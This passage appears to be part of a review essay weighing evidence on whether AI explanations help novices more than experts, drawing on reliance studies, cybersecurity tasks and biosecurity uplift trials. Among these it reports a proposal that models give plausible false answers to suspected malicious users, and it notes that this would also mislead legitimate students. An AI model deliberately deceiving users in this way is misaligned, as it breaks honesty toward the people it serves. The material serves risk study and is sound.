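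Later studies give this pattern partial support. Heemsoth and Heinze saw it when they compared the least and most knowledgeable quarters of their students, but not when they analyzed the whole range. Beege and colleagues found that faulty examples improved the test results of knowledgeable learners and made no difference to the rest. Three other studies found no effect of prior knowledge. Barbieri and Booth found that only the less knowledgeable students benefited, though their comparison group combined students who had studied correct examples with students who had just solved problems.

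On balance, these experiments support Prediction 4, but they test it only weakly. Students who study faulty examples usually know that a step is wrong, because their task is to explain why, and they may also get feedback. In *To Err Is Human, to Explain and Correct Is Divine*, students who worked through interactive faulty examples did better on a delayed test than students who solved problems, and both groups were told whether their responses were correct. Nobody tells a model's user which step is faulty, and the user may discover the mistake only when the task fails.

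Seeing a labelled error also seems to help people judge their own learning. The 2022 study gave 83 university students one correct and one faulty example of a method for mental arithmetic. Students who saw the faulty example first judged more accurately how much they had learned, though the order made no difference to their test scores. Experiments with AI models have found that unlabelled errors in fluent explanations can have the opposite effect.

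Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers and showed them responses from a fictional model called Theta. Some responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta but did not help them tell whether it was right. When Theta was right, explanations raised the share of people who answered correctly from 67% to 78%. When it was wrong, they lowered that share from 22% to 17%. People were also more confident with an explanation in both cases.

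Readers did notice some errors. A few of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people who saw one of these answered correctly 30% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw a consistent explanation. A close reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject well, but a novice can't detect a wrong quantity or a missing step in an otherwise coherent procedure the same way. When there was no explanation, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

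An explanation can improve people's judgement when it gives them something they can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this for one kind of task but not for another. In their first study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in a visual pattern. They got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing a model's answer. Adding an explanation, in words or as a heat map over the image, left accuracy at 49% but made them more confident. A second study, with 100 people, also found no detectable benefit from adding an explanation.

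The third study used verbal reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The 20 people who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, and the 20 who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. The second group did better than the model itself, which got 60% right. When the model was wrong, they corrected it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answers. Explanations by human experts helped less, and people who saw them got 55.5% right.

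Readers can check a verbal argument using only what is on the page, but comparing a description of shapes with a picture is awkward. This probably explains much of the difference, although the explanations for the verbal questions also came from a newer model. It suggests refining Prediction 4 to say that novices can catch errors in reasoning from facts in front of them, but not errors that only background knowledge or an experiment would reveal. A procedure in biology or computer security is likely to contain many steps that can only be checked in those ways.

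Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose problems that readers could not check. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

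People who saw only the answer could barely tell right from wrong, accepting 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 74% and 58%, and those who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% and 54%. Arguments on both sides gave the best balance, at 68% and 47%. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points, so the differences in accepting wrong answers could all be due to chance. The increase in accepting right answers is somewhat more certain. Ordinary stepwise explanations argue only for their own conclusion, so they most resemble the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

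### Asking the next question

A user who gets stuck on a step in a model's explanation can ask what it means, describe what went wrong or request a simpler version. This is something like the individual attention of a tutor, which a printed example cannot give. It ought to help novices most, since they get stuck more often, but only if they realise that they need to ask.

Explanations may make readers less likely to ask follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to ask Theta one. When Theta's answer was right, the figure fell from 71% without an explanation to 28% with one. When the answer was wrong, it fell from 65% to 28%. An explanation can legitimately settle some questions, but these participants felt equally satisfied by explanations of wrong answers. They could not send Theta a question, so the figures measure only intentions. Someone whose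 experiment or program has just failed has a much stronger reason to ask.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, recorded what people asked an AI assistant. They gave 58 non-experts, meaning people who were not security analysts, one of two defensive tasks and compared their work with and without the assistant. Thirty-four people from various backgrounds decided whether emails were phishing attempts, which try to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. The other 24, all computer scientists, looked for signs of an intrusion in network traffic records. They count as partly trained because they were studying or researching security but had no practice at this task.

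| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing alarms that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusions caught | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion alarms that were correct | 73% | 78% |

The gain was larger on the harder task, but each person judged only four to six items. Everyone also did the intrusion task alone before doing it with the model, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

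About half of the questions in the phishing task asked only for a verdict. In the intrusion task only one person asked for one, and most asked the model to analyse particular features, look for anomalies or run a statistical model. Tariq and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the data. But the intrusion group also knew more about computers, and asking for a particular kind of analysis takes some knowledge. Someone with no training might have asked only whether the traffic looked suspicious.

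In the phishing task, the odds of persuading the user were nearly five times as high when the model gave a definite answer as when it gave a tentative one. Across both tasks, people changed a wrong judgement to a right one in 28 cases after consulting the model, and a right judgement to a wrong one in 8. In another 14 cases, they ignored correct advice and stayed wrong. Access to the model clearly helped overall, but users lost some of the possible benefit by trusting it too much or too little. The study included no professional analysts, so we can't tell whether experts would have avoided either mistake.

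In a smaller study, AI advice seemed to help less when questions required finer distinctions. For *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) held two discussion groups with 21 master's students in all, one with AI models and one without. The group with AI did better on routine questions about phishing and passwords, but its answers were inconsistent on one of the hardest items, which required choosing between similar defence strategies. Each group had only about ten people, so this result is at most suggestive.

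The Kenyan shopkeepers' results are a reason not to overstate the importance of skill at asking questions. The weaker shopkeepers asked much the same questions as the stronger ones but still did worse, because the difficulty was in deciding what to do with the answers.

### Skipping what is redundant

Trainees could hardly avoid reading explanations printed inside a wiring diagram, but people who use a model can ask for a short answer, skip to the line they need or ignore the explanation. Redundant text should therefore distract experts less when it comes from an AI model than when it appears in classroom materials, so the remaining support for Prediction 2 is weaker for models.

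Palod and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because they varied the explanation and asked people how familiar each problem was. The table shows how often, as a percentage, people correctly judged whether the model's answer was right.

| Reader's view of the problem | Answer alone | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
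| "I know the answer immediately" | 80% | 79% | 64% | 77% | 62% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47% | 52% | 62% | 61% | 64% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 47% | 57% | 59% | 51% | 57% |

The full reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points among people who could not solve the problem and lowered it by 16 points among those who knew the answer. This difference of about 28 points in favour of the less knowledgeable is consistent with the expertise reversal effect. For a plain argument in favour of the answer, the difference was only about 8 points. The summary barely affected people who knew the answer, as one would expect if the full reasoning harmed them because of its length.

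These figures are suggestive at best, partly because participants rated their own familiarity. The researchers chose problems that few participants would know, so some figures in the top row may come from as few as a dozen judgements. People who claimed to know the answer wrote it down before seeing the model's, which gave them something to compare it with. Participants also judged answers rather than carrying out a procedure.

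Length also seems to affect learning. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that people learned a strategy no better with a model's explanations than on their own, although AI judges had rated the explanations highly. Short explanations by human experts, which focused on the central rule, helped learners who had started out stronger. The comparisons between stronger and weaker learners were exploratory, but they conflict with a simple reading of Prediction 2 because the stronger learners benefited from brief explanations.

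The strongest evidence about real experts comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

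This counts against Prediction 2, but the steps themselves contributed less than the full 7.2 points. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not, so part of the advantage came from better diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all versions were right or all were wrong, the advantage of the step-by-step version was no longer statistically significant. That restriction also removed many of the cases in which AI help could have made a difference, so the result does not prove that the steps were useless.

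The steps also didn't clearly help the radiologists catch errors. They followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw only the diagnosis. The list of possibilities misled them much more often. When its first suggestion was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. Experts can evidently be misled too, and the format of the advice may matter as much as the reader's knowledge.

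For cases within their own specialty, radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning scored about 13 points higher than the group without AI, and those who saw only the diagnosis scored about 8 points higher. These results show no sign that explanations harm experts. But most radiologists would find these cases challenging, so the result fits the classroom finding that guidance can help everyone when a task is hard enough. Prediction 2 remains most plausible for long explanations of tasks that experts already do fluently, and experts have the least reason to request those explanations.

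## Novices answering expert biology questions

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which reported how well novices with AI models could solve the kind of biology problem that worries AI developers. The researchers came mainly from the company Scale AI and from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Dual-use knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons, and "in silico" means the participants did all the work on computers.

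The study had eight sets of tasks. Six were written questions on subjects such as why a virology experiment had failed or how to work with human pathogens. The other two were longer exercises that required programming. Ten people, most of them with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet, so the comparison was largely between the same people with and without AI. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

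Novices in this study were people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. The screening was imperfect, since one participant without AI mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. Participants with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could ask them anything. Stepwise explanations were only part of the help they received, as in most uplift trials.

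### How large the gain was

Novices with AI outscored novices without it on seven of the eight sets. Across all eight, the odds ratio was 4.16 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). If accuracy without AI is 5%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27%.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with AI help, treats 5% and 17% as the accuracies behind the headline and argues that the novices remained incompetent. But the paper reports these figures only after adjusting for variability, so they are not raw scores. The paper analyzed participants' notes with statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, and it probably estimated accuracy in a similar way. Such a model can estimate a typical person's chance of answering a typical question correctly, which may be well below the plain average if a few easy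 questions raise that average.

Zhang and colleagues report raw scores that are mostly higher. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On the test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without it and 41.3% with it. The critic is still right that novices with AI got most answers wrong, but the scoring was strict. Each of these questions listed four to ten statements, and participants scored only if they picked every true one and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Without AI, the novices did little better than that on virology, and a score of 28% takes more knowledge than it would on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

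The largest gain came on one of the programming tasks, where average scores were 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it. About 15 people attempted that task, and the scores are consistent with one in six succeeding without AI and seven in nine with it. Nobody scored on another programming task, with or without AI, which is a floor effect.

The exception among the eight sets was a virology design exercise lasting up to 13 hours. Participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that described the relevant method, so participants could read it instead of searching for the information. If that explains the result, models may help much less once a person has the right source. The instructions to participants also accidentally left out one part of the question.

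The small number of participants is a larger weakness than it appears from the width of the confidence interval. Ten people answered all of the more than 200 written questions, so the results on six of the eight sets depend on how those ten happened to use the models. Most were also paid hourly, with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had only a search engine.

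### Were the questions dangerous?

In about 90% of cases, participants with AI gave no sign in their notes of trouble with the models' safeguards. *Novice Uplift?* calls this unsurprising because only the long virology exercise was sensitive enough to trigger them. That claim is too strong, since SecureBio found in a later evaluation that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the other sets, including the one on human pathogens. The refusals do not prove that the questions were dangerous, because safeguards can also block harmless ones, but some developers' safeguards evidently treat these questions as sensitive.

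Zhang and colleagues accept the critic's other objection, that the study tested nobody in a laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the study with a laboratory trial published the same month, which found no significant improvement in completing the work. The commentary concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

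### Overtaking experts

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

These experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, and they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices had up to 90 minutes for the same kind of question. Extra time alone does not explain the novices' success, because novices without AI had just as much time and their scores hardly improved as they worked. But experts might have scored higher with another hour. It would be fairer to compare them with the novices' answers after 30 minutes, which the study collected, because scores with AI kept rising after that on most of the sets.

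The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, since the novices had no specialty to draw on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists in the original evaluation of the virology test got only 22.1% right, even though they answered questions within their own areas of expertise.

The study gives good evidence that a novice with AI can outscore an unaided specialist on some difficult written questions, but Prediction 1 is about whether the novice gains more than the specialist would from the same help. The table shows the scores experts with AI would need on two of the tests to match the novices' gains.

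| | Virology troubleshooting | Human pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Expert score needed for the same absolute gain | 44.8% | 61.9% |
| Expert score needed for the same relative gain | 121% | 123% |

No one can score more than 100%, so the novices were bound to have the larger relative gain on both tests, however much AI would have helped the experts. Either group could have had the larger absolute gain. Chan and colleagues note that the best model in the original virology evaluation scored 43.8%. An expert who copied that model's answers would have gained about 22 points, almost exactly what the novices gained, and an expert who could also correct some of its mistakes would have gained more. This calculation is rough, because the novices attempted only 60 questions from the test,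 but it shows that the novices' higher scores than unaided experts are little evidence for or against Prediction 1. Testing the prediction requires giving experts the models too, as some trials of biological planning have done.

The comparison also leaves out people with some biology training. Chan and colleagues suggest that those with basic university-level biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If they are right, the largest gains would go to this middle group, which AI companies' safety rules mostly describe. But they offer no data for this argument. Zhang and colleagues' study can't settle the question, because the participants with scientific backgrounds did different tasks from those without.

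### Why the models did better alone

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. On a broader test of biology research skills, models alone scored 63.3%, while novices with AI scored 42.2%.

This was not true for every set of questions. On the human pathogen questions, novices with AI matched the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model at 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model may be particularly valuable for open-ended questions like these. However, the result is too weak to show that novices added anything, because they attempted only 18 questions from that exam, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early after a few participants found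 questions from it posted in full online.

Part of the gap may come from how the novices questioned the models. When the models worked alone on the multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave them each complete question and asked for all the correct statements. Novices often broke questions up. One asked a model to write out a procedure, then looked for the answer choices that appeared in it. Another noticed that the models answered differently depending on whether they had seen the choices, and that they tended to offer only the best answers when the question required every correct one. On a test that gives no credit for partly correct selections, an answer that omits one correct statement scores zero. A novice could correct these elicitation failures without learning any biology.

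The novices also had to decide which answers to believe. The study's analysis of their notes, which an AI model did most of the work of classifying, gives some idea of how they went about it:

| Behaviour recorded in the notes | Share of cases with AI |
|---|---|
| Used a model to find or confirm information | 94% |
| Tried to verify a model's output | 83% |
| Asked a model directly for an answer | 81% |
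| Asked a model for an explanation | 77% |
| Was unsure which model's answer to trust | 52% |

The paper describes these as shares of participants, but they fit a total of 77 cases, and only 57 people took part, so some people were probably counted more than once.

Participants relied heavily on the models but did not trust them completely. One participant found that two models gave conflicting answers about whether one of the options was acceptable, and did some outside reading to settle it. Checking is sensible, but it only helps if the novice can tell which answer is right. If a model is right half the time and a novice working alone is right one time in ten, then a novice who overrules the model without a good reason replaces an answer that has a 50% chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended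 to do better, which fits this reasoning. It does not prove that deferring caused the better scores, since people may defer more on easy questions, where the models are usually right.

In its own summary of the study, Scale AI concludes that the risk depends heavily on how people use a model, as well as on the model's capability. That is true of these participants, but it offers limited reassurance, because the simplest way to close the gap is to trust the model more, which works better as models improve. SecureBio reports that the leading models have passed its human expert baselines and that their scores are still rising.

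The contribution of explanations is less clear. Asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% finding information and 12% detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the participants were mistaken. They estimate that AI raised by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, but made no significant difference to how often people gave their own reasons for an answer. They infer that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanation does.

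The inference is weak. The interval around the 37 points runs from 6 to 67, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's simpler counts, where a major correction appeared at least once in 17% of cases with AI and 10% without. People can also follow a model's explanation without writing their own. One participant who worked on the human pathogen questions with AI used it to explain the topics and to produce and check answers, but felt they were finding answers more than learning the principles. Many others may have done the same, and their scores would look equally good.

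### Errors that novices cannot see

The study cannot directly test Prediction 4, that errors harm novices more than experts, because no experts used the models and the paper does not compare novices' results when a model was right and when it was wrong. It does show that novices who can't judge an answer accept some wrong answers and fail to recognise some right ones. If novices with AI scored half as much as models alone on molecular biology, they must often have failed to recognise right answers, unless they were asking very badly or using much weaker models.

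The wrong answers they accepted seem to have done little damage to their scores, because novices without AI got so few questions right anyway. Participants' confidence was also somewhat more justified with AI. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. But people with AI claimed very high confidence much more often. More than half of their completely certain answers were still wrong, and in a laboratory each of those errors could waste weeks of work rather than just lose a mark.

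Zhang and colleagues propose using this weakness as a safeguard. They argue that a refusal prompts a malicious user to look elsewhere, while a plausible but false answer could increase the user's confidence and waste their effort. The study did not test this proposal, which depends on novices being unable to spot errors (Prediction 4). Its participants could compare several models, and about half of the time they noticed reasons to doubt which one was right. A deliberately false answer would probably work best on a novice who consulted only one model, and it would mislead a legitimate student just as well.

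## Novices and experts writing biological plans

Some researchers have given AI models to both novices and experts. In these trials, participants write a plan for a complex biological project, such as recreating a known virus. Specialists grade the plan, but nobody carries it out. Most results come from AI companies' system cards, the reports that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

### How specialists grade a plan

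A plan is a harder test than a set of separate questions, because one bad step can ruin the whole project. Graders usually use a rubric that lists what a sound plan must contain and gives points for each item. The rubric Anthropic used to test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

A plan can therefore earn most of the points and still be useless. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. If every plan were equally likely to fail at each of the 18 places, and the failures were independent, fewer than 1% of plans with that average would have no critical failures. With an average of 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would call the result notable, about 15% would have none. Real failures are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that removing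 the last few failures matters much more than removing the first few.

The rubric can also affect how much experts seem to gain. An experienced biologist may lose points for leaving out a routine step that colleagues would assume. A model usually writes such steps out, so part of an expert's measured gain may come from a fuller write-up rather than better knowledge. Models working alone can lose points in the same way. Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than earlier models on one automated virology test, and Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that often skipped small steps.

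Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the writer could get the materials or do the manual work. Anthropic points out that the virus task remains difficult for experts, however good the plan.

### The first trials

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published by OpenAI in January 2024, describes an early trial with 50 experts who had doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. About half of each group had only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

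Taken at face value, the results contradict Prediction 1, that novices gain more than experts from the same explanation. However, the students were partly trained rather than novices, and groups of about 25 people are too small for this comparison. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' gains would be about 1.6 points, but their gains in accuracy differed by only 0.63. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current models. Its mistakes may have held students back more than experts, as Prediction 4 implies, and a more accurate model would reduce that disadvantage.

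In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared attack plans written with and without AI models and found no significant difference in their viability. The study included experts, students and novices, but it had only 36 participants, and the safeguards on the public models they used hindered them.

### Novices with a few hours or a few days

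Anthropic ran several trials with novices in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic was interested in people with basic technical backgrounds, so some of these novices may have been partly trained.

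In the earlier trials, Anthropic saw a modest improvement, and even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The Claude Opus 4 system card, from May 2025, reported a larger gain, with average scores of about 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4.

A trial from November 2026 had a very different result. Reflection, a company that releases models for anyone to download, tested whether its new model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial, in which 20 people with no scientific or technical education, and at most an undergraduate degree, spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other source of information. A specialist graded the plans on 14 items, with extra credit for getting further through the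 sequence of stages.

The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1, not far from Beam's.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial could not measure uplift directly because everyone had a model, but it does suggest an upper limit. Nobody can score below zero, so the average uplift in these groups was at most 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3.

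The score of 56 is harder to interpret. Kimi K3 may have supplied nearly everything in that plan, or the participant may have been unusually persistent or good at questioning a model. For public safety, one capable novice in ten could matter more than the average score. But with only ten participants, the true share of such novices could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The difference between the two models may also reflect their safeguards more than their knowledge. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 65% and Kimi K3 at most 36%. Anthropic's novices used a version of Claude that was meant never to refuse.

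Novices with Opus 4 scored 63% in 2025, while a typical novice with the much newer Kimi K3 scored zero in 2026. Models did not become worse at biology in between, but the two trials were run differently. Anthropic's participants had a different task, several times as long to do it, and internet access as well as the model, and Anthropic's graders used a different rubric. These differences illustrate why Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study.

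### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic has also repeatedly asked biologists with PhDs to write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The table shows their average scores next to those of the novices who used Opus 4. For the first three groups of biologists, Anthropic gives the score with AI and its ratio to the control group's score, so the score without AI is the first number divided by the second. The figures for Mythos Preview come from a chart and are approximate. The gains use unrounded scores where those are available.

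| Participants and model | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 times |
| Biologists, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31% | 40% | 10 points | 1.32 times |
| Biologists, Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 50% | 22 points | 1.82 times |
| Biologists, Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 67% | 33 points | 1.97 times |
| Biologists, Claude Mythos Preview | 37% | 64% | 27 points | 1.7 times |

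The groups were small. Ten biologists used Opus 4.5 and 11 worked without it, while 12 used Mythos Preview and only six were in its control group. The time allowed also varied. The Opus 4 groups had two days, the Opus 4.5 groups four, and the Mythos Preview group three, although Anthropic later described the working time in both of the last two trials as 16 hours.

Results also varied for reasons that had little to do with the models' abilities. Biologists who used Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, scored only 52%. Anthropic published this score in a system card that also revised the Opus 4.5 score from 67% to 61%. If the control group's score stayed the same, the revision would lower the uplift from 1.97 to 1.8 times.

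The trials show more clearly that AI helped than how much it helped. Biologists with AI did better than the control group in every trial, and Anthropic describes the difference for Mythos Preview as significant. The average number of critical failures also fell, from 9.6 with Sonnet 3.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. However, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best plan from the Mythos Preview group still had two critical failures.

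Before the Opus 4.6 trial, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal. It then lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflects the difficulty of turning a protocol into physical work. Mythos Preview would have met the old threshold but missed the new one by a wide margin. The change is defensible, since a plan with four fatal mistakes does not work, but it shows how much the interpretation of these trials depends on a threshold the developer chooses.

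Models also helped with less familiar problems. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to design new biological methods, and those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

These results count against Prediction 2, that experts gain nothing from explanations or do worse with them. Only a large bias could produce gains of this size if the true gain were zero, and fuller write-ups probably can't explain the drop in critical failures.

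However, many of these biologists were probably only partly trained in the task they attempted. Anthropic calls the biologists in the Opus 4.5 trial experts, but describes those who tested Mythos Preview as having no background in biological weapons or defence. In a later trial, seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls these chemists non-experts. None of the trials looks separately at people who had done the same work many times, for whom Prediction 2 is most plausible.

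### When specialists and generalists both have AI

Two exercises come closer to separating task-specific expertise from a general education in biology. In 2026, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI models and gave each pair 16 hours to solve a problem in crop protection. Some of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the others were general microbiologists. Independent specialists graded the results.

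With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

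Neither exercise had a group without AI, so we don't know how far ahead specialists would have been without it. If they would have been far ahead, the generalists must have gained more from AI, as Prediction 1 implies. But in the second exercise, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If they were right, both kinds of team would have scored close to zero without it and gained about equally. Because a skilled AI user was present, the result is also less relevant to a novice working alone, who would have to handle the elicitation too.

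The specialists were still slightly better at spotting problems. For example, they noticed a technical trade-off that Mythos 5.1 had not mentioned. Across its tests, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. This observation supports Prediction 4, that errors harm novices more, but Anthropic gives no figures for it.

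Biologists with PhDs missed errors too. Ten of them used Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic reports that graders found cases where the model added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem.

Some newer models have had less of this testing. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used only automated biology tests, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes biology tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that mostly examine the model alone. Only one test involved people. Two experts tried to get dangerous ideas out of the model, and there was no comparison group. A commentary on an Anthropic system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, argues that tests for the most serious risks have come to rely more on informal judgement because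 models keep passing the formal ones.

Informal judgement is unreliable when so few people are involved. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on only three experts to assess the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. If three experts can disagree that much about one model, an average for experts depends heavily on who takes part.

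### Did experts gain more than novices?

OpenAI's is the only one of these trials with separate published gains for more and less experienced people on the same tasks, and the experts gained slightly more. A second comparison is possible for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic gave to both novices and biologists, with up to two days in each case and Deloitte involved in the grading. The novices gained more, both in points (38 against 22) and in relative terms (2.5 times against 1.8).

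Both measures favour Prediction 1, and the two groups started from almost the same score, so the novices' larger relative gain does not just reflect a lower starting point. But biologists with PhDs scored about as well on their task as novices did on theirs, so the biologists' task must have been much harder or their graders much stricter. The novices may have gained more because Opus 4 was better at their task. The 16-point difference is also not much larger than the unexplained changes between Anthropic's own trials, such as the drop of 9 to 15 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

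Another result suggests that novices will gain more as models improve. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol five times as an agent, working through the task itself with software tools. These plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model, and scored as well as those from the upper half of that group. The biologists' own knowledge evidently added little on average. A novice who could get the same plan by handing over the whole task would match the biologists after starting much lower. No trial has tested this with novices, and novices who answered Zhang and colleagues' biology questions often did worse than the models alone.

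Specialists who tested Anthropic's models by hand gave seemingly conflicting accounts of who benefits most. Several who tried Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, although one cautioned that people may overrate help in an unfamiliar field because they can't see the errors. But in the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Both could be true, because the chemistry finding may be about the quality of the final work rather than how much it improved.

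On this evidence, Prediction 2 is wrong for trained biologists who attempt a hard and partly unfamiliar task. Prediction 1 remains unsettled because the published results of these trials don't include separate gains for novices and practised specialists who wrote the same plan.

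## Novices in a real laboratory

A plan that impresses specialists can still fail in the laboratory, where its author has to handle equipment and notice when a sample has gone bad. Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices with this practical work by giving 153 of them the use of a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and call the trial the largest public one of its kind. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

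### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group.

The tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a larger construct (DNA assembly), and producing a harmless virus. The novices also did a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and later measured the amount of genetic material in a sample.

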